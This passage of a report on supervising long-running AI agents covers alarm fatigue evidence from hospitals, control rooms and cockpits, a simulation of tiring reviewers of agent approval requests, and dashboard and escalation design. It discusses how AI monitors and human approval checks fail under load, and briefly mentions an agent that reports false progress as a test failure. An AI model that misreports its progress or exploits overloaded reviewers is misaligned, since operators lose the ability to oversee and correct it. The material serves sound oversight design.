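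Norman contrasts the autopilot with a human first officer, who would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Agents could make similar remarks. An agent whose requests keep failing may retry with longer and longer pauses, without telling the operator anything until it gives up. A short note after the fifth retry would give her time to act. Norman warns that nobody yet knew how to produce such remarks in general, because a programmer can easily write one for a known problem but not for an unexpected one. He also warns that constant comments would irritate the crew.

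In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead of a heart attack. No automation was involved. The first officer had told the captain that the approach was too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied. His silence therefore carried almost no information, like the silence of a training job that is quiet nine times out of ten.

United Airlines tested crews in a simulator by having captains pretend to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. Airline rules require pilots to answer each other's calls, so a missing answer is a sign that something may be wrong. If an agent had to acknowledge requests within a minute, its operator could interpret silence the same way.

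Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that pilots using newer cockpit systems often asked, "What is it doing now?" Such surprises were most likely when the crew didn't fully understand how the automation worked, and it acted without a recent instruction and gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. All three conditions are common in a long agent run. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, such as flying past the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they sometimes had little time to recover.

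*Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, a study of pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, found that more advanced automation still surprised pilots and seemed to create more opportunities for them to step in late or not at all. Researchers have since disagreed about whether to explain such surprises by how individual pilots think or by how crews and machines make sense of a situation together. The field study in *Models of Automation surprise* fit the second explanation well, which is a reason to improve the feedback operators get as well as telling them to pay more attention.

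### Progress bars and waiting

Progress bars exist to make waiting less uncertain. In 1985 the computer scientist Brad Myers had 48 students run database searches with and without one, and 86% liked having it. He later recalled that people did not much mind an inaccurate bar and still preferred it to none.

Later experiments showed that the way a progress bar moves can distort people's sense of progress. In 2007 Chris Harrison and colleagues showed people pairs of progress bars that took the same time to fill. Bars that sped up towards the end seemed faster, and those that paused near the end seemed slower. In 2010 Harrison and two colleagues found that moving stripes on a bar could make a wait seem about 11% shorter.

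These studies concern waits of seconds or minutes in which the user has nothing to decide, so a progress bar that gives a pleasant but false impression does little harm. The same impression can be harmful when someone is supervising an agent, because a smoothly moving bar removes the unease that would have made her check. A spinner that turns for as long as the program is open is even worse, since it shows only that the program is open.

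A progress percentage requires a known total. A training job with 100 rounds can accurately show 63% completion, but the length of an agent's search for a bug isn't known in advance. For such tasks, a display could show when an independent measure last changed and how long similar runs have taken. A message such as "No new test has passed for 50 minutes; this usually takes 10 to 20" is less reassuring than a progress bar, but it gives the operator a reason to check on the agent.

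### What would show when silence is safe

The figures in the probability example are invented because nobody has published real ones. To obtain them, researchers would need to follow many long runs and determine, minute by minute, whether each was working, waiting, looping, crashed, disconnected or finished. They could then calculate how often healthy runs go quiet and how often a quiet run has stalled. Each type of task would need separate figures, because a silence that is normal in model training may be alarming in a web search.

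Researchers would also need to plant failures, as in a test of how many runs one person can monitor. These should include a hung website, a loop whose steps vary slightly, an agent that reports false progress and a failure of the monitor itself. For each combination of heartbeats, activity logs and outside measures of progress, the researchers would record how long operators took to detect the failures, how many healthy runs they wrongly suspected and how much work or money was lost before detection.

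Exception-based supervision would be justified for a given kind of task if very few silent runs turned out to have stalled, and if the harm from those few was smaller than the burden of the checks needed to find them. To be 95% confident that fewer than one silent run in 100 has stalled, researchers would have to examine about 300 silent runs and find no stalls. An operator who has left 20 agents alone without trouble has much weaker evidence, because she could easily have had the same record even if one silent run in 30 had stalled.

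## How many alerts a person will act on

If an agent's silence is hard to interpret, an obvious remedy is to have agents and monitors alert the operator more often. People who favour approval requests or very sensitive monitors assume that each extra alert adds some safety, since at worst the operator wastes a minute on a harmless action. Supporters of exception-based supervision reply that an extra alert can reduce safety by using up attention the operator will need for a more serious alert later.

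The first alert of the day almost certainly helps the person receiving it, but by the five-hundredth, another alert may well do more harm than good. The point at which this happens depends on how many of the alerts are worth answering and how people respond when most of them aren't.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor that looks for harmful actions can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful action, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. An alert that flags a harmful action is a hit, and precision is the share of alerts that are hits.

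Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All actions | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The operator receives about 58 alerts, of which nine are genuine. Precision is therefore about 15% (9 ÷ 58.5), even though the monitor classifies 95% of actions correctly. As with silent runs, most alerts are false because harmless cases are so much more common.

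A larger share of alerts are false when the agent is safer. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same monitor still raises about 51 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them are genuine.

Designers can usually make a monitor more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches all ten harmful actions and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The operator gets 208 alerts, with a precision of about 5%. If she judges every alert perfectly, the new setting is better, because she stops ten harmful actions instead of nine.

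Real operators make mistakes, though. Suppose an operator with 58 alerts stops 90% of the harmful actions she is shown, or 8.1 actions. To stop as many with 208 alerts, she would need to stop at least 81% of the harmful actions shown. The two sides disagree, in effect, about whether her rate would fall below 81% with more than three times as many alerts to read.

### How people treat unreliable alarms

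In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had volunteers work on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About nine in ten volunteers answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were genuine. The others tended to answer all of them or none. In the same year, David Getty and colleagues found that people also respond more slowly to warnings when fewer of the past ones were genuine.

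Matching her response rate to the monitor's precision is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. At 15% precision, she would respond to about 15% of the alerts and stop between one and two of the nine harmful actions. A less sensitive monitor might catch only seven harmful actions but flag just 0.5% of the harmless ones. Its precision would be about 59%, so she would stop four harmful actions, about three times as many as with the more sensitive monitor.

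The volunteers could judge the alarm by little except how often it had been right. An operator can also read the command an agent wants to run, and if she does, she should do better than this calculation suggests.

Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is continuing with other work when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found roughly this pattern in a 2006 study of pilots flying simulated drones. Pilots whose warning system missed faults watched the raw readings more closely and had less attention for their other tasks.

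A 2007 follow-up by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms damaged both habits and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Exception-based supervision needs both habits, so an over-sensitive monitor is a problem for it.

Experienced professionals do not always react this way. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined how US air traffic controllers responded to automatic warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half the warnings were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower and no less likely to respond. The controllers had advantages that an operator who has been in a meeting all afternoon does not: they had the radar picture in front of them, could check a warning in seconds and had often spotted the problem already.

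### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have the most detailed records of how often alarms go off. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

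Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored heart traces and other readings. They judged 88.8% false, so precision was about 11%, a little lower than in the invented example. Only about a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm.

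A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One produced 5,725 of the 12,671 rhythm alarms, because the heart signal was too weak in most of the recording channels for the software to count every beat. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, because the heart rate stayed between 130 and 135 and nobody had raised the alarm limit from 130. In cases like these, correcting one setting would spare staff thousands of alarms.

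A true alarm may not require action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Measured precision therefore depends on whether a "genuine" alarm is one that was accurate or one that required action.

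In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital to measure how they responded to alarms, which the San Francisco records do not show. Half of the 40 sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

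They then looked at alarms that might signal a threat to life and went off when no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child's monitor in the two hours before it.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
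|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly overall after more useless alarms. On the ward, the median response time barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of new alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour.

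Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the study cannot show that the alarms caused it. Bonafide and colleagues did not randomly assign nurses to noisy or quiet monitors, and their sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse might also have known that a particular child kept kicking a sensor off. The researchers deliberately approached nurses whose patients had many alarms, and the nurses knew they were on camera.

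A larger follow-up study in the same field found several other influences on how quickly nurses respond to alarms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists time spent working, the severity of the child's condition and the number of patients per nurse among the factors that affected response time.

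Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the follow-up were actionable, or one in 235. If checking an alarm took a minute, a nurse who checked them all would spend almost four hours per actionable alarm. Some of what looks like fatigue may be a sensible choice to finish caring for the patient in front of her, but the danger is that an actionable alarm also waits ten minutes.

It is also unclear how strongly alarm exposure and fatigue are linked. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and have not established the size of its link with alarm load. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A survey that small could easily miss a modest difference.

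### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If useless alarms slow people down, removing them should help, and hospitals can remove them. Boston Medical Center changed the alarm settings on a heart unit and reported in 2014 that audible alarms had fallen by 89%, with no harm from missed events. In 2018 Bonafide's group published a trial in which staff on randomly assigned hospital units discussed the children with the most alarms at daily safety meetings. Alarms fell for those children, but not detectably across whole units.

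A short delay before each alarm sounds could also remove many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Many had probably ended before a nurse could have reached the cot. A delay would spare the staff those alarms, but warnings for babies in real trouble would also come later.

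There is less evidence that people respond better afterwards. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive care nurses' responses before and after the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms. The share of alarms they handled effectively, by finding the cause and dealing with it or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms. Because the study only compared the periods before and after, other changes in the meantime may have contributed to the rise.

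It is even harder to show whether patients do better. Among the 461 patients in San Francisco, only six had ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more, not counting the one with the implanted device. A trial that counted deaths or injuries from missed alarms would need very many patients to detect even a large improvement.

Cutting alarms can also remove information that people use. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed attempts to reduce alarms in industrial plants and concluded that they had worked less well than their designers expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. An alarm that needs no action may still help someone follow what a plant is doing. This supports keeping every run visible, although a screen can show that information without sounding an alarm.

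### Alarm floods in control rooms

Power stations and refineries have a different problem from hospitals. Operators there may get a tolerable number of alarms on an ordinary day, then hundreds when something breaks.

In March 1979, a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the President's Commission that investigated. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The engineering firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms, but the Commission found that nobody had resolved it.

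The panel was cluttered before the accident too. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many already on, an operator learns very little from one more, whereas pilots in a dark cockpit know where to look when a single light comes on.

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the storm disrupted several of the refinery's units. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the causes. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up behind it. The operators had no overview of the process on their screens, and they responded less effectively because there were so many alarms.

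The regulator's full investigation counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. It also found that 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were classed as high priority, so the priorities did little to help operators choose between them.

Both accidents show how a system with an alert for every fault can leave people unable to use any of the alerts. In each, one failure set off many alarms, much as the loss of a cloud service could make 12 agents report 12 separate problems at once. Alarms were not the only cause of either accident. At Milford Haven, the false valve reading and the lack of an overview would have made the fault hard to find even with few alarms. The operators had also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

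Safety engineers usually assume that a plant operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten when a safety function depends on it, according to HSE's *Control systems*. They may assume a rate as low as one in 100, but no lower, if exceptional care has gone into the alarms, instructions and training. If people reviewing an agent's approval requests also failed one time in ten, they would let through a tenth of the harmful actions they were meant to stop.

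### Where the alarm-rate targets come from

Industry has responded to such accidents with limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The two best-known sets come from publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, and from ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
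|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 alarms in 10 minutes |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes | Fewer than 10 in any 10 minutes |

EEMUA considers one to two alarms in ten minutes manageable during normal running. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets of up to 288 alarms a day, or two every ten minutes. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Under the definition used by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

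These round numbers began as the judgement of experienced engineers. The first edition of EEMUA 191 appeared in 1999, after a survey for the Health and Safety Executive found that operators received an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. The survey did not show how many they could handle. The latest edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), is the fourth.

Support for the limit of ten came later. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes how researchers filmed operators handling emergencies in a realistic simulator. They timed each kind of response and estimated that an average alarm took 49 seconds. Other research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about one minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

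Reising and Montgomery also measured whether plants met the targets, using data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged fewer than one alarm in ten minutes, and roughly another quarter averaged fewer than two. Only two consoles came close to meeting the limit for emergencies, and those two may have had a quiet month. At 24 of the 37, the operator had received more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. The companies tended to send data from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse.

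Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes how researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the limits directly. Students ran a simulated pipeline with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally fast at every rate up to ten, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) draws on this kind of test to recommend no more than one alarm a minute, as the simulator recordings had also suggested.

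*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators with between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. Their response times rose from 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate to almost 26 at the highest, where a backlog began to form. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms would take about 13 minutes, longer than the ten available. The operators kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

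The researchers conclude that the official targets are conservative. They also point out that a limit on alarms means little unless it specifies the operator's other duties, and the people in their tests had none. An hour is also too short to show what happens at the end of a 12-hour shift, or after a year in which most alarms turned out not to matter.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to approval requests from AI agents, using a computer simulation with no human reviewers. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An AI model gave the less obvious actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the rest. The software allowed any action that scored below a chosen threshold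 and sent the others to the simulated reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability is the chance of correctly stopping a dangerous action. It depends on how many reviews have come before:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews, reliability is 1, so the reviewer makes no mistakes. After that, each review lowers reliability by the slope, which Turan set at 0.02, until it reaches the floor, r_min = 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

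If the threshold for escalating an action to a reviewer is high, the software allows dangerous actions without asking. If it is low, the reviewer sees nearly every action, tires and starts approving dangerous ones. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
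|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. The recommendation reversed when Turan scored the software as if the reviewer never tired. With a missed catastrophe counted as 50 times worse than a needless request, the best policy was then to escalate almost everything.

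Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Because the curve falls with every extra review, the simulation is bound to penalise needless requests. It shows how the trade-off would work if people tired in this way.

Turan filled the set with hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous by the study's own labels, so even a perfect monitor would have escalated that many. Far fewer actions are harmful in ordinary use, so the best escalation rate for a real agent should be far lower than 64% or 72%.

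The comparison below applies the same formula to the 1,000 actions from the earlier example. It assumes a capacity of 25 alerts and harmful actions spread evenly among the alerts. The third policy uses a stricter monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Policy | Alerts | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
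| Monitor that catches 90% | 58 | 9 | 7.3 |
| Monitor that catches 80% | 18 | 8 | 8.0 |

The monitor that catches fewer harmful actions does better here because it never pushes the reviewer past the limit of 25 alerts. If the reviewer could read 60 alerts attentively, the other monitor would do better, because the reviewer could read all 58 of its alerts and stop nine harmful actions. Choosing between the monitors therefore requires knowing how fast real people tire.

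The formula simplifies the reviewer in other ways. It counts reviews but not time, so 58 requests in an hour have the same effect as 58 spread over a week. It also ignores recovery, although Mackworth's radar watchers avoided most of their decline by taking breaks. Finally, it assumes that reviewers start out perfect, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Turan's figures therefore probably understate how much gets through.

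Whether an alert is false also depends on who judges it. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, whose labels agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If real operators differ as much, alerts that seem reasonable to one person could annoy another as false alarms.

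### How far alarm research applies to agents

Approval fatigue may show up as very fast responses, so slow responses would be a poor measure of it. An approval request stops the agent until the operator makes a decision. A tired operator who wants the run to continue has to respond, and clicking "allow" is usually the quickest way to restart the agent. Many hospital alarms don't interrupt the patient's treatment or require a decision, and they often end by themselves, so a tired nurse can carry on with other work and arrive late or not at all.

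Each false alarm also does more harm when the agent stops work to wait for an answer. An operator who ignores a needless request leaves the agent idle, whereas a nurse loses nothing by ignoring a false alarm. The operator therefore has a reason to approve requests quickly or turn them off, and that pressure is weaker for nurses on a busy ward.

Alerts about stalled runs are closer to hospital alerts, because they don't stop anything and an operator can put off dealing with them. The hospital studies suggest that an operator who gets false stall alerts all day will take longer to look at the next one.

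A request from an agent can also contain more information than a hospital alarm. In the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, the text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to walk to the room to find out what was wrong. An operator can see the agent's proposed command at once, so she has a better chance of separating real alarms from false ones if she understands the command.

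Control-room alarm limits need adjusting for how long each alert takes to handle. The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is based on trained operators who knew their plant taking 49 seconds per alarm. An agent's question may require the operator to remember the task, read some code and think about the consequences. If that takes three minutes, the same 80% limit on the operator's time allows between two and three questions in ten minutes. If a problem takes 20 minutes to understand, it allows one every 25 minutes.

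Those rates apply to emergencies, when the operator does nothing else. On a normal day, one 49-second alarm every ten minutes takes up about 8% of a plant operator's time. At the same share, someone overseeing agents could answer one three-minute question every 37 minutes, or about 13 in an eight-hour day. This estimate borrows a standard from plant operation and leaves out the time she needs to get back to her own work. Even so, the hundreds of requests that some agents produce in a session appear to be far more than anyone could review properly.

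The total has to include alerts from all of a person's agents. Six agents that each ask five questions a day produce 30 a day, and the problem wouldn't be visible in any single agent's settings, where five looks reasonable.

### An experiment with real reviewers

Turan proposes replacing the assumed fatigue curve with one measured on people. Such a study would have to separate the number of alerts from their precision. In everyday use, a more sensitive monitor raises more alerts and a smaller share of them are genuine, so an operator who starts approving everything may be tired of the volume or may have learned that the alerts are usually wrong.

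Researchers could recruit people who already use agents for their own work and randomly assign them to receive five, 20 or 80 approval requests a day for a month. In each group, half the people would receive requests of which 2% were harmful, and the other half would receive requests of which 20% were harmful. Participants would agree beforehand to hidden tests, and the software would block every planted harmful action whatever they answered. Some people should receive notices that let the agent carry on instead of requests that stop it, to test whether forcing a decision makes people more careful or just quicker to click.

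The quiet, low-precision group would be the hardest to study. Someone who gets five requests a day, of which 2% are harmful, sees a harmful one about every ten working days, or about twice in the month. Telling an 80% refusal rate from a 70% one takes about 290 harmful requests per group, so this group alone would need around 145 people. It would need more if some people were consistently more careful than others.

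The researchers should count the harmful actions stopped as a share of all those the agent attempted, including those that no monitor flagged. Otherwise, a monitor that flags almost nothing could look excellent because people read its few requests carefully. The researchers should also record when people took breaks, to find out whether a night's sleep restores their attention or whether they still click "allow" out of habit the next morning.

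If people refused harmful requests as often at 80 requests a day as at five, with precision held constant, more requests would take more time without reducing safety, and the case for asking often would be much stronger. If the refusal rate fell steeply as requests increased, that would support exception-based supervision and show roughly how many requests a day one person can handle. If refusals depended mainly on precision, operators could handle many alerts as long as most were worth reading, and better monitors would help more than a daily limit.

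## Designing the dashboard and the escalation rules

Someone overseeing agents has time for about 13 three-minute questions in a working day, by the standard borrowed from plant operators. A good dashboard shows her the state of her runs without using up any of those questions, and good escalation rules reserve them for decisions that need her.

The few recommendations below that rest on experiments with people who supervise agents are labelled "tested". Those labelled "carried over" come from control rooms, hospitals, cockpits, software operations or distributed computing, and those labelled "reasoned" follow from how agents work but have not been tried. Even "tested" slightly overstates the evidence, because the ParallelPilot trial compared a whole set of tools with none, so we can't tell which part helped.

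### What current products show

Claude Code's agent view shows each session in one of six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed or stopped. Live phone notifications for GitHub's Copilot agent use four states: in progress, waiting for user input, idle and finished (GitHub, 2026). Neither list includes a state for a run that has stalled or one whose condition the software cannot determine. Anthropic defines a session as "working" whenever Claude is running a tool, even if that tool hung an hour ago.

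OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a sidebar with the agent's plan, its sources and the files it has produced. While the app is in the background, it notifies the user by default when a task finishes or needs approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, one user complains that approval requests are too easy to miss because the button can appear small and low on the screen, with no clear notice that the task is blocked.

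Some developers make their own status display. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes putting a coloured dot in each Codex thread's title to show whether the thread was ready for his decision, needed his input or was stuck, though he has since stopped using the dots. A custom display can also take its data from the software that runs the agents. In Claude Code, a single command lists every session's state and what it is waiting for, in a format other programs can read. Anthropic recommends the command for status bars and schedulers.

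### A rule for each state

Eight states are enough to tell an operator whether a run needs her and why.

| State | When a run enters it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Needs you | A question or approval request blocks part of the work, or the agent is idle with work left and nothing scheduled to wake it | Tested for questions; the idle rule is reasoned |
| Unknown | Some part of the run has sent no reading for five minutes, or two readings conflict | Carried over |
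| Failed | The agent or a job it needs has ended with an error | Tested |
| Stalled | The run still responds, but no independent measure of progress has changed within the limit for the current step | Tested with inactivity as the sign; using progress is reasoned |
| Ready for review | The agent reports that it has finished, and the required files exist | Tested, without the file check |
| Waiting | A named outside event has to happen first and is not overdue | Reasoned |
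| Working | An independent measure of progress has changed within the limit | Reasoned |
| Closed | The operator has accepted or stopped the run, and nothing it started is still going | Tested for acceptance; the rest is reasoned |

A run that meets several rules takes the state nearest the top of the table, and its row lists the others.

The idle rule would have caught the problem at 14:40 in the invented run. The agent had stopped, the product list and the test were unfinished, and no timer or completion notice was going to wake it. The rule works without anyone foreseeing that a link might expire, but it needs a list of what the run has to deliver, such as the checklist that a separate agent writes in Project Progress Desk.

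A dashboard needs a separate "Unknown" state because an old reading can look exactly like a current one. Claude Code's Remote Control lets people follow a session from a phone or browser, but Anthropic warns that its lost-connection message doesn't show whether the agent is still working. A dashboard that loses its connection should show "Unknown since 15:20, last seen working" instead of leaving "Working" on the screen. The refinery operators at Milford Haven, who saw a false valve reading, would also have been better off seeing "Unknown".

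Five minutes is only a starting guess, but it is longer than the two-minute burst of lost heartbeats on the link between Switzerland and Japan. The software should also try to reach the run by another route before it alerts anyone. If "Unknown" still appears every hour, the connection needs repair.

### What each row contains

Here is how the invented run could look at 15:30.

| Field | Content | Basis |
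|---|---|---|
| State, and since when | Needs you, since 14:40 | Carried over |
| Last verified progress | 50 minutes ago: test file saved | Reasoned |
| Waiting for | You, to have the product list fetched (ready since 15:10); a cloud machine (since 14:06) | Reasoned |
| Open work in other tools | Training job in queue; supplier's website open in browser | Reasoned |
| Next expected event | Download link expires at 17:10 | Carried over |
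| Evidence | Supplier's page, cloud job page, test file | Reasoned |
| Stop | Stop the agent, or stop the agent and the training job | Reasoned |

The start times matter because in the drone experiment most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed. Each row in Agent view instead shows how long ago the session was created. A session that began four hours ago and asked a question one minute ago therefore looks older than one that began an hour ago and has waited 50 minutes for an answer. The operator has to open a preview panel to see the waiting time.

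The reason to show the next expected event is that pilots were often surprised by automation that gave them little idea of what it would do next. Agent view shows a countdown to the next round for sessions that repeat on a schedule. One event is probably enough, because forecasts of future bottlenecks distracted the drone operators.

Ye and colleagues add each account's remaining usage quota to the top of their overview. This is worth copying because an exhausted quota can halt several runs at once (reasoned).

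Evidence links should lead directly to the evidence, such as the cloud job page, and not to the agent's account of it. The links also have to keep working. When an operator uses agent view to run a shell command as a background job, the row and its output disappear about five minutes after the command ends, so the dashboard should save a copy.

A stop control should be labeled with what it stops, because ending the agent leaves a rented machine running. It should also sit well away from any control that deletes work. In Claude Code's agent view, Ctrl+X stops a session, and a second press within two seconds deletes it from the list. Deletion can remove uncommitted changes in a working copy that Claude made for the session. It leaves the transcript intact, and Claude Code blocks some deletions, for example when saved changes exist nowhere else. But a person trying to halt a misbehaving agent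 is likely to press the key twice, and could still lose uncommitted work.

### Which run comes first

Agent view already sorts sessions by how much they need attention, but its bottom group, "Completed", includes failed and stopped sessions as well as successful ones. A failed session can therefore appear below sessions that are running without problems.

A better order uses slack, the time left before something goes wrong minus the time needed to prevent it. Suppose three runs need the operator at 15:30:

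- One was emailing customers when the dashboard lost contact with it. Harm may be happening already, so its slack is zero.
- The recommendation-model run has 100 minutes until the link expires, and fetching the file takes two. Its slack is 98 minutes.
- One asked an hour ago which colours to use in a chart that nobody needs until Friday. Its slack is several days.

Sorting by the latest message could put the chart at the top. Ranking by priority comes from control rooms, which have long ranked alarms this way, but calculating the rank from slack is an inference. Rows should also stay put while the operator is using the list, or she may stop the wrong run.

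### Time limits for each kind of step

The rule for "Stalled" needs a limit for every kind of step. These are invented starting values for the recommendation-model run.

| Step | Usual time | Limit | Automatic check at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Under a second | 1 minute | Is the process alive? |
| Running the tests | 4 to 6 minutes | 12 minutes | Has another test finished? |
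| Preparing the product list | 1 hour | 75 minutes | What does the supplier's page show? |
| Waiting for a cloud machine | Varies | None; check every 5 minutes | Can the job still finish on time? |
| Training, in 100 rounds | 3 minutes a round | 10 minutes without a finished round | Is the machine busy? |

The training limit applies to each round because, if it applied to the whole job, a crash in the first minute would go unnoticed for five hours.

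An operator could later set each time limit so that 99% of healthy steps finish within it. Six agents that make 3,600 tool calls in a day would still exceed their limits about 36 times, even with nothing wrong. Exceeding a limit should therefore start an automatic check that alerts the operator only if it finds no progress.

Those checks have to run somewhere that won't fail along with the agent. Codex can wake on a schedule to check on long-running work, which helps with a slow job. But according to OpenAI's *Automations*, automations tied to a project run only while the app is running. If the app closes, the checks stop and nobody receives a warning. The monitor needs to send its own heartbeat to a different machine (carried over).

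### Four places to send an event

Where an event should go depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it could do, and how soon. What counts as soon depends on how often the operator checks her queue. If she checks it every two hours, an event is urgent when serious harm could occur before the next check.

| Destination | What belongs there | Required action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Routine, reversible events | None | Carried over |
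| Periodic digest | Reversible events that might change her view of a run | Skim the list and reopen anything that looks wrong | Reasoned |
| Queued question | Decisions that can wait until the next check | Choose an answer | Reasoned |
| Immediate interruption | Serious harm that is under way or could occur before the next check | Act now or hand over | Carried over |

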